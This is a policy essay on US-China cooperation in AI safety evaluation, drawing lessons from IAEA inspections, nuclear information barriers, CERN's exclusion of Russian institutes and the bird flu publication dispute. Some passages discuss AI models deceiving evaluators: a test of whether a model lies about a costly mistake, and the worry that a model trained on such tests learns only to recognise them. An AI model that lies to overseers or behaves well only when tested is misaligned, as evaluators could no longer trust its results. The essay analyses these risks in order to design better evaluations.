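Multilateral bodies mostly handle published knowledge. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the first International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review of existing research. In July 2026, 29 countries joined China's new World AI Cooperation Organization, which aims to help developing countries catch up in AI. A report from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese body close to the country's internet regulator, made a more ambitious proposal. It called for cross-border early warnings supported by shared evaluation tools and testing platforms, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of Concordia's newsletter.

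Official talks have been rarer. The two governments held one round in Geneva in May 2024, where the Chinese side complained about American technology restrictions. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026 they agreed to resume talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of that discussion, which probably made agreement easier.

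Within a week the US and China had agreed on an incident channel and a regular dialogue. The announcement by China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), mentioned risks, benefits and incidents, but not testing. On 10 November Bessent went further, saying he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

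Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump opposed global AI rules, while Xi called for safety coordination (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By early December neither government appeared to have published any evaluation method received from the other, so it is unclear whether that exchange has begun.

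### Four ways that sharing could backfire

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

- The work might speed up AI development everywhere, including its dangerous parts.
- It might help the rival more than it helps the country that is ahead.
- It might expose secrets about something other than AI, such as the weak points of a country's computer networks.
- It might give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

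The paper applies these risks to four kinds of work. Cooperation looks easiest on verification research and common protocols, because the parties can mostly stick to what they already know. Shared infrastructure is harder, since computers bought for safety research can also train models for weapons. Evaluation methods are also hard to share, though how hard depends on what is being tested. Testing whether a model produces biased content requires no military secrets, while testing its hacking ability may require a detailed picture of the networks it could attack.

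Elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability, is the biggest worry within evaluation. Telling a model to "think step by step" raised scores on many tests, and developers now build that instruction into some products. An elicitation technique can thus improve the model for everyone who uses it. The test can also help a developer who wants a dangerous ability, because it shows whether each new version is getting closer.

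Bucknall and colleagues base these conclusions on reasoning and examples, and do not measure how much any shared test has helped a rival. They also leave out most of the benefits of sharing. Readers can therefore use their ranking to identify the safer projects, but not to decide whether a risky one is worth doing.

### Three packages for Shanghai

Suppose the American institute that tested Heron wanted to send something to evaluators in Shanghai. Bucknall and colleagues don't rate the packages below, so these ratings are rough inferences from their four risks.

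| Risk | Statistical practice | Test of deception | Hacking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up AI everywhere | Very low | Low | Low to moderate |
| Helps the rival catch up | Very low | Low to moderate | High |
| Exposes other secrets | Very low | Low if the scenarios are invented | High |
| Gives an opening for harm | Very low | Low for documents, higher for joint testing | High for joint testing |

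Statistical practices, such as how many tasks to run and how to report uncertainty, are useful to share even between countries that show each other nothing else. Suppose both governments promised to send an alert when they were 95% confident that a model could solve more than half of some class of hacking tasks. An American institute that saw 130 successes in 200 tasks would have a 95% interval of about 58% to 71%, and would send the alert. A Chinese institute that saw 13 successes in 20 tasks would have the same success rate but an interval of about 43% to 82%, and could stay silent without breaking the promise. The governments could fix this by agreeing on a minimum number of tasks, without showing each other the tasks themselves.

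Whether to share the deception test is less clear. In one scenario, Heron manages an invented company's accounts, makes a costly mistake and has to explain it to a manager. The evaluators compare its explanation with the logs and repeat the scene with stronger reasons to lie. Sharing this method would not reveal a weapon or a real network, but a developer could train its model on the scenes until it passed, and the model might learn only to recognise the test. Detailed results are more sensitive than the method, because a list of situations in which an American model lies would help anyone trying to manipulate it.

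The institute could reasonably publish a few sample scenes and the scoring rules and keep the rest private. The Chinese evaluators could write their own scenes, and both sides could run them on a downloadable model. If the two sets of scenes gave very different results, the evaluators could discuss why without exposing an unreleased product.

Evaluators should keep the full hacking test within their own country. One task draws on a classified report, and a rival could learn from the elicitation software how to get much better performance from a model like Heron. American law would probably require a licence for parts of the package, and the Chinese draft could ban an equivalent package from leaving China. Both sides could still run ExploitBench, the public set of browser flaws, on the same downloadable model and compare settings and scores.

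The United States and China both let evaluators report an unfixed flaw to the product's maker, though American evaluators would have to check whether a Chinese maker was on the Entity List. But companies that sell network products in China must report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, so an American who privately warns a Chinese router maker may also be telling the Chinese government, possibly before a fix exists.

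### Is it wise to help a rival test its models?

The best argument for sharing is self-interest. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that people can use a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. If a Chinese developer misses a dangerous ability because of poor testing, it may publish the model's weights, and criminals in America can download them the same day. Better Chinese testing would therefore protect Americans even if China never shared the results.

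There is good evidence for part of this argument. Competent evaluators do miss abilities, as Japan's first score for GLM-5.3 showed. Even allied institutes had to compare their software before their maths scores agreed, so rivals who have never compared methods will probably disagree more. It is less certain that developers would act on a better test. Z.ai's staged release is encouraging, and Concordia reported in October that Kimi's makers had curbed the model's help with cyberattacks. But commercial pressure to release remains strong in both countries.

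Sharing safety technology with an enemy also has a precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that early versions were simple enough to describe without giving away weapon secrets. Statistical practice can also be described without revealing anything sensitive, but most hacking tests can't, because the details that make them good also help an attacker.

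The strongest argument for refusing to share rests on this overlap. A test that reveals a dangerous ability can guide a team that wants to build it, and a detailed failure report shows an opponent where to attack. Step-by-step prompting is evidence that an evaluation technique can become a product feature. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is another case of safety work that also made models more useful. But both techniques spread through open research, and they don't show how much a rival would gain from one more test when it already has ExploitBench and hundreds of other public tasks. The gain is probably small for tests like the public ones and much larger for secret tasks and elicitation methods that were hard to develop.

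Critics of the talks also doubt China's motives. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (McGuire) argues that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. The Geneva complaints fit that view, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained open after the November summit. But the United States and China have reached narrow agreements. In November 2024 they agreed to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control, and in September 2026 they agreed on the incident channel. Neither agreement required anyone to share a sensitive test.

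Beijing has its own reasons to refuse. CAISI reports mostly on Chinese models, so if a Chinese evaluator explained how to get the best hacking performance out of Kimi, CAISI might publish the result in its next report. The American hacking benchmark is classified, so China couldn't expect much in return. Former American officials told Chow that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, which gives Chinese officials a reason to say less.

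For now, the case for refusing to share secret hacking tasks and strong elicitation methods is convincing, but the case for withholding statistics and sample tests of deception is weak. The incident channel gives both governments a practical reason to start with statistics. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If Beijing receives a message that an American model has become dangerously good at hacking, its officials may mistake the warning for a boast unless they know how many tasks the Americans ran and what they counted as success.

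## How do nuclear inspectors handle nationality and secrets?

Since the 1960s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations-linked body in Vienna, has sent inspectors into countries that distrust one another. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons accept "safeguards", which are inspections and accounts meant to show that their uranium and plutonium aren't going into bombs. The agency hires people from around the world and lets each country refuse individual inspectors. CAISSI, by contrast, does not hire foreigners.

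### Approving an inspector

Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153, from the early 1970s), the agency's Director General sends the state each proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The state has 30 days to accept or refuse and doesn't have to give a reason. If it refuses, the agency proposes someone else. The state can also withdraw its approval at any time. These rules are older than the treaty. An IAEA document from 1960 already gave states 30 days to answer and a continuing right to object.

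A state may fear that an inspector from a hostile country will spy on it. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran promised to generally allow inspectors from countries it had diplomatic relations with, which left out Americans.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces how this led to the Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The protocol also changed the rules for approving inspectors. Its text is reproduced in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997).

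| | Standard agreement | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the state to answer | 30 days | Three months |
| If the state doesn't answer | No approval | The inspector counts as approved |
| Visa | "As quickly as possible" | Within one month, for multiple entries, valid for at least a year |
| Later withdrawal of approval | At any time | At any time |
| Repeated refusals | The Director General can refer them to the agency's Board | No new rule, so the standard agreement still applies |

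The Protocol gives states longer to answer, but they can no longer block an inspector by not replying. The visa deadline similarly stops a state from approving an inspector and then delaying the visa.

The agency refers a state's repeated refusals of inspectors to its 35-country Board of Governors only if they would impede inspections. The Board can call on the state to act. If the agency can't verify that nuclear material is still in peaceful use, the Board can report the state to the UN Security Council. A state faces no penalty for rejecting one inspector, or several if the agency can find adequate replacements.

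Approval normally lasts for years, so the agency can give as little as 24 hours' notice of some inspections. It has to name the inspectors in the notice, but the state has already vetted them. AI institutes could copy this. Pre-release tests can be so short that even a 30-day check would finish too late if it started when the model arrived. If Washington approved a list of British and Canadian evaluators in advance, it could still object to one of them instead of shutting out every foreigner, as it did in June 2026.

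### Iran removes the experts

On 16 September 2023, Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors who specialised in uranium enrichment, the process that makes uranium usable in reactors or, at higher levels, in bombs. Grossi wrote in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023) that Iran had removed about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for the country. Diplomats told reporters that Iran had removed eight inspectors, who were French and German. Iran's foreign ministry called the step retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023).

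Grossi, the agency's head, condemned the move as disproportionate and unprecedented but conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it. The four Western governments demanded that Iran reverse it immediately (German Federal Foreign Office, *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors*, 2023). In November Grossi still called it a "very serious blow" to the agency's work (Reuters, *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says*, 2023). The Board took no action at that month's meeting (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*).

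Iran hadn't barred the agency, and other inspectors could still visit its enrichment plants. But a replacement with the same job title may not notice that a pipe is in the wrong place. A government that wanted to weaken an AI test could likewise approve many foreign evaluators and refuse the two who were best at elicitation.

A larger dispute has since overtaken this one. When Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency stopped its fieldwork for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, according to an IAEA (2025) report. On 25 June, the day after the fighting ended, Iranian lawmakers voted to suspend cooperation, and the president approved the move a week later. Grossi said this domestic decision did not change Iran's treaty obligations (UN News, 2025). Under the new law, cooperation could resume only after Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions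 had been met, according to a second IAEA (2025) report.

Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. Iran took no steps to carry it out and declared it terminated after the Board passed a critical resolution in November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. By February 2026 Iran had let inspectors visit nearly every undamaged facility at least once, but it told the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while the threats against it continued (Sentinel Colorado). The United States and Israel resumed strikes on 28 February. Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant.

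Iran still says it will meet its obligations in full once conditions allow. Reza Najafi, its ambassador to the agency, argues that blaming Iran for the disruption blames the victim instead of the aggressor (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster, 2026). Grossi told the Security Council in October that granting access was Iran's "legal obligation" (*UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, Al-Monitor, 2026). In November, the four Western governments repeated their demand for access and pointed out that the agency has been unable to keep track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, Murphy, 2026). The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material.

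Iran has a fair point that inspectors can't work normally at sites another country is threatening to bomb. But that doesn't explain why Iran won't account for the uranium, and the agency says it could send inspectors back at short notice.

### Who works for the agency?

The IAEA has roughly 2,500 staff from more than 100 countries, including around 300 safeguards inspectors. Under its founding statute, the agency should hire mainly for competence and integrity, and then recruit from as many countries as it can. Staff may not take instructions from any government, including their own. The agency also borrows "cost-free experts", whose governments pay their salaries. They bring skills the agency couldn't otherwise afford, but their governments have some choice over who goes.

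Most professional staff leave after about seven years, and many go back to jobs in their own country's nuclear industry or government. The agency relies on a duty of confidentiality that continues after they leave. It can dismiss a current employee for a leak, but it has no courts, so only a government can prosecute.

Under the standard agreement, the agency may also require only the minimum information it needs. If a state considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, inspectors must be willing to study the drawings on the state's premises and leave them there. The agency may not pass what it learns to any other state, except for specific information its Board needs, and it shares information internally only with staff whose duties require it. It can publish summaries if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree.

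Inspectors wipe dust samples from surfaces to look for traces of undeclared work. By mid-1997 the agency had taken such samples at eight enrichment plants and at heavily shielded laboratories in 26 states. The agency also protects these samples by keeping them anonymous while laboratories analyse them, so a chemist can find suspicious uranium without knowing where it came from. An AI institute could do something similar by sending Heron's biology answers to a foreign virologist for marking without naming the model. This would protect the developer's secret, though the answers might still be dangerous or need an export licence.

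Secrets are probably most likely to leak through the governments that receive the agency's reports. On 13 November 2026 the agency circulated a confidential report on Iran to its member states, and journalists had seen it the same day (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is*, 2026). The report also described Iran's complaint about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran asked the agency to make sure that nobody disclosed or misused the information it held. Iran's worry is reasonable even if nobody has taken the offer, because an inspector with years of experience in the country would be an obvious target for it.

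The International Network of AI institutes might face the same kind of leaks if its ten members circulated unpublished findings. Securing evaluators' notes wouldn't help much if ten ministries had copies of the report.

### When the secret is a bomb design

Most safeguards secrets are commercial, or concern where nuclear material is and how well a state guards it. Weapon designs are harder to handle because the NPT forbids the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to help any other state acquire the bomb, and forbids those other states to seek such help. If a Brazilian inspector studied a working warhead design, the agency might have spread the knowledge it exists to contain. US secrecy rules for nuclear weapons would also prevent American officials from explaining a design to that inspector.

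The agency has usually let nationals of nuclear-armed states handle weapon designs. When the Security Council told it to find and dismantle Iraq's nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 war, the agency brought in weapons specialists from those states. Ordinary safeguards inspectors know how to measure uranium but aren't trained to recognise a bomb component or judge whether a design would work.

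In South Africa the problem was smaller, because the government had dismantled six bombs and destroyed most of the design documents before it revealed the programme in March 1993. Weapons experts joined the agency's team to check the government's account, while other inspectors compared years of operating records with the amount of highly enriched uranium that South Africa still had. Much of the verification was this accounting, which people of any nationality could do.

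When Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, it had seemingly complete weapon design documents, bought from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. IAEA staff from nuclear-armed states, who had backgrounds in weapons work, examined them. The documents were then flown to the United States under IAEA seal, and the agency kept the right to consult them there. This prevented more people from seeing the designs, but it left the agency dependent on one of its most powerful members for access to its own evidence.

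States without nuclear weapons had to trust a few specialists from the countries that already had them, which in Iraq's case included its government's main enemies. UNSCOM, the UN Security Council's separate commission for Iraq's non-nuclear weapons, relied heavily on experts lent by governments. In 1999 the press reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made the accusation much harder to dismiss. That year the Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees.

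Specialists from nuclear-armed states can still be independent. In March 2003, an IAEA team led by Jacques Baute, a French weapons expert, showed that some US-supplied documents about Iraqi uranium purchases were forged. But France opposed the coming war, so this wasn't a difficult test of Baute's independence from his own government.

The Security Council had restricted access in the same way in December 2002, when Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes. The five permanent members, all nuclear powers, received the full text, while the ten elected members received a version without the passages that might help someone build a weapon.

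An AI body could adopt the same rule and show hacking or biology tasks only to countries that already have the most advanced models. But a country can have excellent virologists without having a frontier model, and AI has no equivalent of the NPT to specify which countries may know what. Kenya's institute would have little reason to accept being permanently excluded.

### A machine that shows only a light

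Another approach is to let inspectors from any country get an answer without seeing the secret measurement. In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative, meant to let the agency check that plutonium from dismantled weapons was never reused in new ones. Some of the plutonium would still have been in the shape of weapon parts. Its exact mass and mixture of isotopes (atoms of the same element with different weights) could reveal details of the weapon's design, so the agency couldn't just weigh it and record the result.

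The three parties developed an information barrier, equipment that lets an inspector see an agreed answer but not the measurement behind it. It would work as follows:

1. The host brings a closed container into a room, and nobody opens it.
2. Shielded detectors record the gamma rays and neutrons that come out.
3. A computer uses the gamma rays to calculate the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. Weapons plutonium contains relatively little of the former.
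4. It combines that ratio with the neutron count to estimate the mass.
5. It compares each result with a limit that both sides agreed in advance.
6. The inspectors see a green or red light for each question, and the equipment erases the data.

The inspectors therefore learn that the container holds plutonium, that the ratio is below 0.1, and that the amount of plutonium exceeds an agreed minimum, but not by how much.

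The host has to be sure that the box doesn't leak or store secrets, while the inspectors have to be sure that the host hasn't rigged it to show green every time. If either side builds the box alone, the other has good reason to distrust it. Inspectors can test it on plutonium samples that aren't secret, including some that should produce a red light. But a rigged box could work correctly only during the test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests.

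One remedy is to make many copies with very simple electronics. Suppose the host supplies ten boxes, and the inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and three others to take apart. The host's best strategy for cheating would be to rig two boxes, which would give it about a 13% chance of getting a rigged box into use without the inspectors finding the other one. This assumes the inspectors would recognise a rigged circuit. They also couldn't take apart the box they had used, because the host would worry about what it might still contain.

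The engineering worked reasonably well. A demonstration at Los Alamos in 2000 showed that a barrier could measure real weapons plutonium and show the result only as lights, and Russian scientists later built and demonstrated their own system. But the Initiative ended in 2002, and neither country had placed any plutonium under this kind of inspection. The legal text was nearly ready, but neither government was obliged to sign it, and political interest had faded.

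### Britain and Norway rehearse an inspection

In 2007, Britain and Norway began studying whether inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could verify that a nuclear power had dismantled a warhead. Both were bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Norway's scientists had to help design the procedures and equipment without learning anything about British weapons.

Britain and Norway swapped roles for their first full exercise, held in Norway in 2009. Norwegians played the hosts, from a fictional nuclear-armed state, and the British played inspectors from a fictional state without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead's plutonium. Swapping roles made an accidental leak impossible, because the hosts knew no weapon secrets. It also showed the British how little an inspector gets to see. In a second exercise, in Britain in 2010, Norwegians were the inspectors.

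The inspectors followed the "warhead" through its dismantlement using seals, cameras and a jointly built information barrier. They could be fairly confident that nobody had swapped the object along the way, but they couldn't establish that it had been a real warhead at the start. The barrier would show a green light for any container of the right plutonium, whether or not it had ever been part of a weapon, so a cheating state could dismantle a convincing fake and keep the real warhead.

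Inspectors could get around this by storing measurements of a warhead known to be real behind another barrier and comparing each warhead with them. But they would first need to confirm that the reference warhead was real. Choosing it at random from a missile ready for launch would help, since a state is unlikely to keep fakes on its own missiles, but inspectors would then need access to some of the most closely guarded places in the country.

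AI evaluators have a version of this problem. If a machine showed the Canadians a green light when Heron solved more than 20 of the 40 tasks, they would still need to know that the machine had tested the same Heron that customers would get, and that the model's abilities had been properly elicited. Computing techniques with a similar purpose don't remove that need by themselves.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

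Several researchers have proposed an "IAEA for AI". Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes developing it from the International Network and later adding monitoring and data-centre inspections. States that refused to take part could lose access to advanced chips. To limit what the agency's auditors learn, data centres could send them anonymised reports on chip use.

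The agency's staffing rules are the easiest part to copy. An AI agency could recruit from many countries, let each government object to named inspectors, and treat silence as consent. But a state that uses this veto should face consequences, which Iran did not. An agreement could, for example, require the Board to act once a state had refused a certain share of the specialists in one field.

The comparison is weaker on the duty to let inspectors in. Nearly all states without nuclear weapons have accepted a binding duty, while AISI depends largely on voluntary access. But the countries that matter most in AI, those with the most advanced models, correspond to the nuclear powers, which made much weaker promises. According to a 2004 U.S. Senate report, the American version of the Additional Protocol lets the U.S. government exclude anything of "direct national security significance". The government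 alone decides what that covers, and the IAEA can't challenge the decision.

Where the United States does admit inspectors, it can cover equipment, remove papers, switch off computers or let only individual inspectors into certain areas. Other countries can also use this "managed access", but they must still let the agency do enough to give credible assurance that nothing is hidden. An AI agreement modelled on the American exception would probably let the United States withhold its classified hacking benchmark, and perhaps some of the models, from inspectors.

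Inspectors can also measure amounts of uranium and plutonium. At the end of a check, the agency states how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. It uses a unit called the "effective kilogram", which reflects how close uranium is to being usable in a weapon. For most enriched uranium, this is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. The 440.9 kilograms that Iran had enriched to 60% come to 440.9 × 0.6², or about 159 effective kilograms. The same weight of Bushehr's 4.5% fuel would come to less than one.

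There is no such unit for hacking ability, and a model's score depends heavily on elicitation. Belfield would count chips instead. Only one to three companies in the world can carry out many of the steps in chip production, while controlled nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Counting chips could reveal a secret training run, but Canada wouldn't learn from the count what the finished model can do. Belfield accepts that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if large concentrations of chips became less important, either because algorithms improved or because training was spread across many sites.

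Nuclear technology also changes slowly enough for diplomacy to keep up. The Additional Protocol was approved in 1997, six years after the discoveries in Iraq, and a 1997 method for measuring plutonium still works. AI models, by contrast, took about a year to go from failing all of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks to solving most of them. An AI treaty could set the rules for approving inspectors and protecting secrets, but it would have to let technical staff change the tests without renegotiating the treaty.

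Another difference is that companies own most of the secrets in an AI model, whereas governments own the secrets in their warheads and can agree among themselves who may see them. The IAEA has long experience with private firms, since it inspects commercial enrichment plants and has to protect their industrial secrets. But it deals with them through the state, which signed the agreement and can order the operator to admit inspectors. An American AI developer would probably want its own veto over inspectors, at least to keep out anyone who might work for a rival the following year. A government that granted this veto would also need to limit it, or the developer could do what Iran did and reject the inspectors most likely to find something.

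## What do CERN and biosecurity show about restricted collaboration?

While the IAEA sends foreigners to inspect secret sites, CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has very few secrets, so scientists from rival countries have worked together on its experiments since the Cold War. Biologists also prefer to publish openly, but some of their findings could help someone start a pandemic. Biology is therefore a closer but less encouraging comparison for AI evaluation than physics.

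### CERN's rule of openness

Twelve European governments founded CERN in 1954. Under its *Convention For The Establishment Of A European Organization For Nuclear Research*, the laboratory has "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. A laboratory that does no weapons work has few results worth hiding, so it can publish openly, and when the results are public, governments have little reason to worry about which foreigners work there.

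A state can become a full member of CERN only if every existing member agrees. Full members pay according to their national income and each have one vote on its governing body, the CERN Council. Associate members pay less and have no vote. Lithuania, an associate member, plans to ask for full membership, according to Diena.lt's *Premjeras prašys CERN priimti Lietuvą visateise nare*.

CERN's own jobs generally go to citizens of member and associate states. But CERN has fewer than 3,000 staff, while more than 10,000 visiting scientists use its machines. These scientists work for universities that belong to the collaborations running each experiment. To join a collaboration, an institute needs the approval of the existing institutes and must sign a memorandum about the money, equipment and labour it will provide. The United States isn't a member state, so an American physicist would struggle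 to get a permanent post at CERN, but she could spend her whole career on one of its experiments.

AI institutes could copy this division between staff and visitors. Canada's institute could join the Heron project by sending two engineers and continuing to pay them itself, and the citizenship rule for American civil servants wouldn't prevent this. NIST already hosts foreign researchers as associates. The openness rule is much harder to copy, because a hacking test has military uses whatever its designers intend, and publishing all of it would help attackers.

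### How CERN cut its ties with Russia

On 8 March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status. In June it decided to end its cooperation with Russia and Belarus when their five-year agreements expired, and it confirmed the decision in December 2023. The Russian agreement ended on 30 November 2024.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine, about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN (Physics Today, *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*, 2024). They included several hundred from an international institute in Dubna, near Moscow, which kept its own agreement with CERN. In September 2024, CERN said that ending its collaboration with Russian institutes would affect some 500 people (The Moscow Times, 2024). The day before the collaboration ended, fewer than 350 of the scientists still belonged to a Russian institute (blue News,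 *Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia and Belarus*, 2024).

The CERN Council's resolution, quoted in World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*, does not affect Russian citizens who work for institutes elsewhere, so about 90 scientists who found posts in Europe or the United States could stay. CERN's staff helped scientists look for such posts, giving priority to people who were essential to running the machines and to those who couldn't safely go home, for example because they had signed statements against the Russian government. Roughly 100 PhD students who had to leave kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

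After CERN's decision, it and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in Russian contributions to running the experiments and another 50 million francs' worth of equipment for upgrades. They also had to pass on the know-how of people who were leaving. They had more than two years to do this, whereas Anthropic had 90 minutes when the US Commerce Department cut off foreign users of its models in June 2026.

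### Excluding a state, an institute or a person

The CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status, which kept its government out of Council meetings but didn't remove anyone from an experiment. The Council also ended the agreement with Russia, which shut out the staff of Russian institutes, including those who weren't Russian. CERN never barred people based on Russian nationality alone.

CERN's choice suited its purpose of ending cooperation with institutes whose leaders had supported the war. A physicist who opposed the war could leave her institute and carry on at CERN. But the same rule would be a poor defence against spying, because a physicist who moves from Moscow to Milan can still be coerced through threats to relatives in Russia. CERN could overlook this because it had little for a spy to steal. An institute that wants to protect its elicitation software can't judge people only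 by their employer.

For less sensitive work, though, restricting people by employer is fairer than restricting them by nationality, and easier to explain. If AISI decided not to work with Chinese state laboratories, it could still hire a Chinese engineer who had left one, after checking that person's circumstances.

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna shows how hard it can be to say which country an employer belongs to. It is an international organisation with 16 member countries, mostly in eastern Europe and Asia, and its own rule, which *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) compares with CERN's, requires its results to serve only peaceful purposes. But nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its employees come from Russia. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist at CERN, points out that JINR works with at least 78 Russian institutes that are under sanctions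 for trying to obtain goods for the military. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) reports that 13 of CERN's 23 member states voted in June 2024 to end its agreement with JINR, short of the two-thirds majority they needed.

JINR's scientists therefore stayed, under restrictions. CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* confirms that measures from March 2022 remain in force. No new joint projects can start, and only people who already worked with CERN can take part. Two physicists told The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, that the limit on participants was meant to stop scientists from using a job at Dubna to get around the ban. It also excludes any young Chinese or Vietnamese physicist who takes a job there. Hannes Jung, a German physicist, wants to keep the link as a channel of communication, but if no students can join, it will end as its members retire.

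A similar question could arise with China's World AI Cooperation Organization. If the United States barred Chinese institutes from a joint test, it would have to decide whether a Kenyan employee of that organisation counted as Chinese.

A country is also harder to exclude if it has a stronger legal right to take part. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026) reports that Russia still has a role in ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, despite EU sanctions. Russia is a full treaty partner and supplies parts of the machine, and the treaty has no clause for expelling a partner. To exclude Russia, CERN only had to let an agreement run out. Britain's access to unreleased American models is weaker than either arrangement because it depends on the developers' goodwill.

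### Leaving an institute off the paper

Particle physics papers list every member of a collaboration as an author, often thousands of people, along with their institutes. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, some physicists refused to be listed beside Russian institutes that had backed the war. The main collider experiments held back journal papers for about a year while their members argued about the listings.

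In early 2023 they agreed to keep the scientists' names and drop the names of their institutes. Parsamyan and Tessarotto (2023) set out how COMPASS, a smaller CERN experiment, would do this. In its papers, COMPASS would describe a Dubna physicist as belonging to "an international laboratory" with a CERN cooperation agreement. It would not thank Russian funders or JINR, but an institute could ask for a certificate confirming its contribution. Belle II, an experiment in Japan, removed everyone's affiliations instead. According to Research Professional News' *A physics experiment in Japan is allowing Russian co-authorship*, Allen Caldwell, a spokesperson for another CERN experiment, said many people doubted that this would last because institutes would insist on seeing their names.

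American and Chinese evaluators could use neutral wording like this if they wrote a joint paper that neither government wanted to endorse. But a reader of an AI evaluation needs to know who ran it, because a state laboratory may want its own country's model to look good. Leaving out the affiliation matters less in physics, where thousands of co-authors have checked the result.

### Who would belong to a "CERN for AI"?

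Politicians and researchers have often proposed a "CERN for AI", but they disagree about who should be allowed to join. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the phrase in February 2025 for a European partnership that would give scientists and companies of all sizes the computing power to train very large models. Its membership could be fairly open. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a much more closed consortium of states called MAGIC, which would be highly secure and the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits.

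The comparison with CERN fits the first kind of project much better. Visiting physicists can take CERN's data home, but a laboratory that trained dangerous models would have to stop its visitors from taking the weights. It would therefore need to vet them, and its members would have to agree on whose vetting to trust, which CERN's members have never had to do. CERN's rule that new members be admitted unanimously would also let any one member keep out a country whose evaluators the others wanted.

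### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble human airways. Few people were known to have caught H5N1, nearly all of them from birds, but it had killed more than half of them. Fouchier wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to spread between mammals and so cause a pandemic. He sent his paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose team at the University of Wisconsin had done similar work, sent his to *Nature*.

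The US government, which had funded the research, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) points out that the board had no legal power over publication. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Fouchier had already announced the main finding, so the argument was only about the methods and the exact mutations. The AI equivalent would be withholding an evaluation's transcripts after its pass/fail result had become public.

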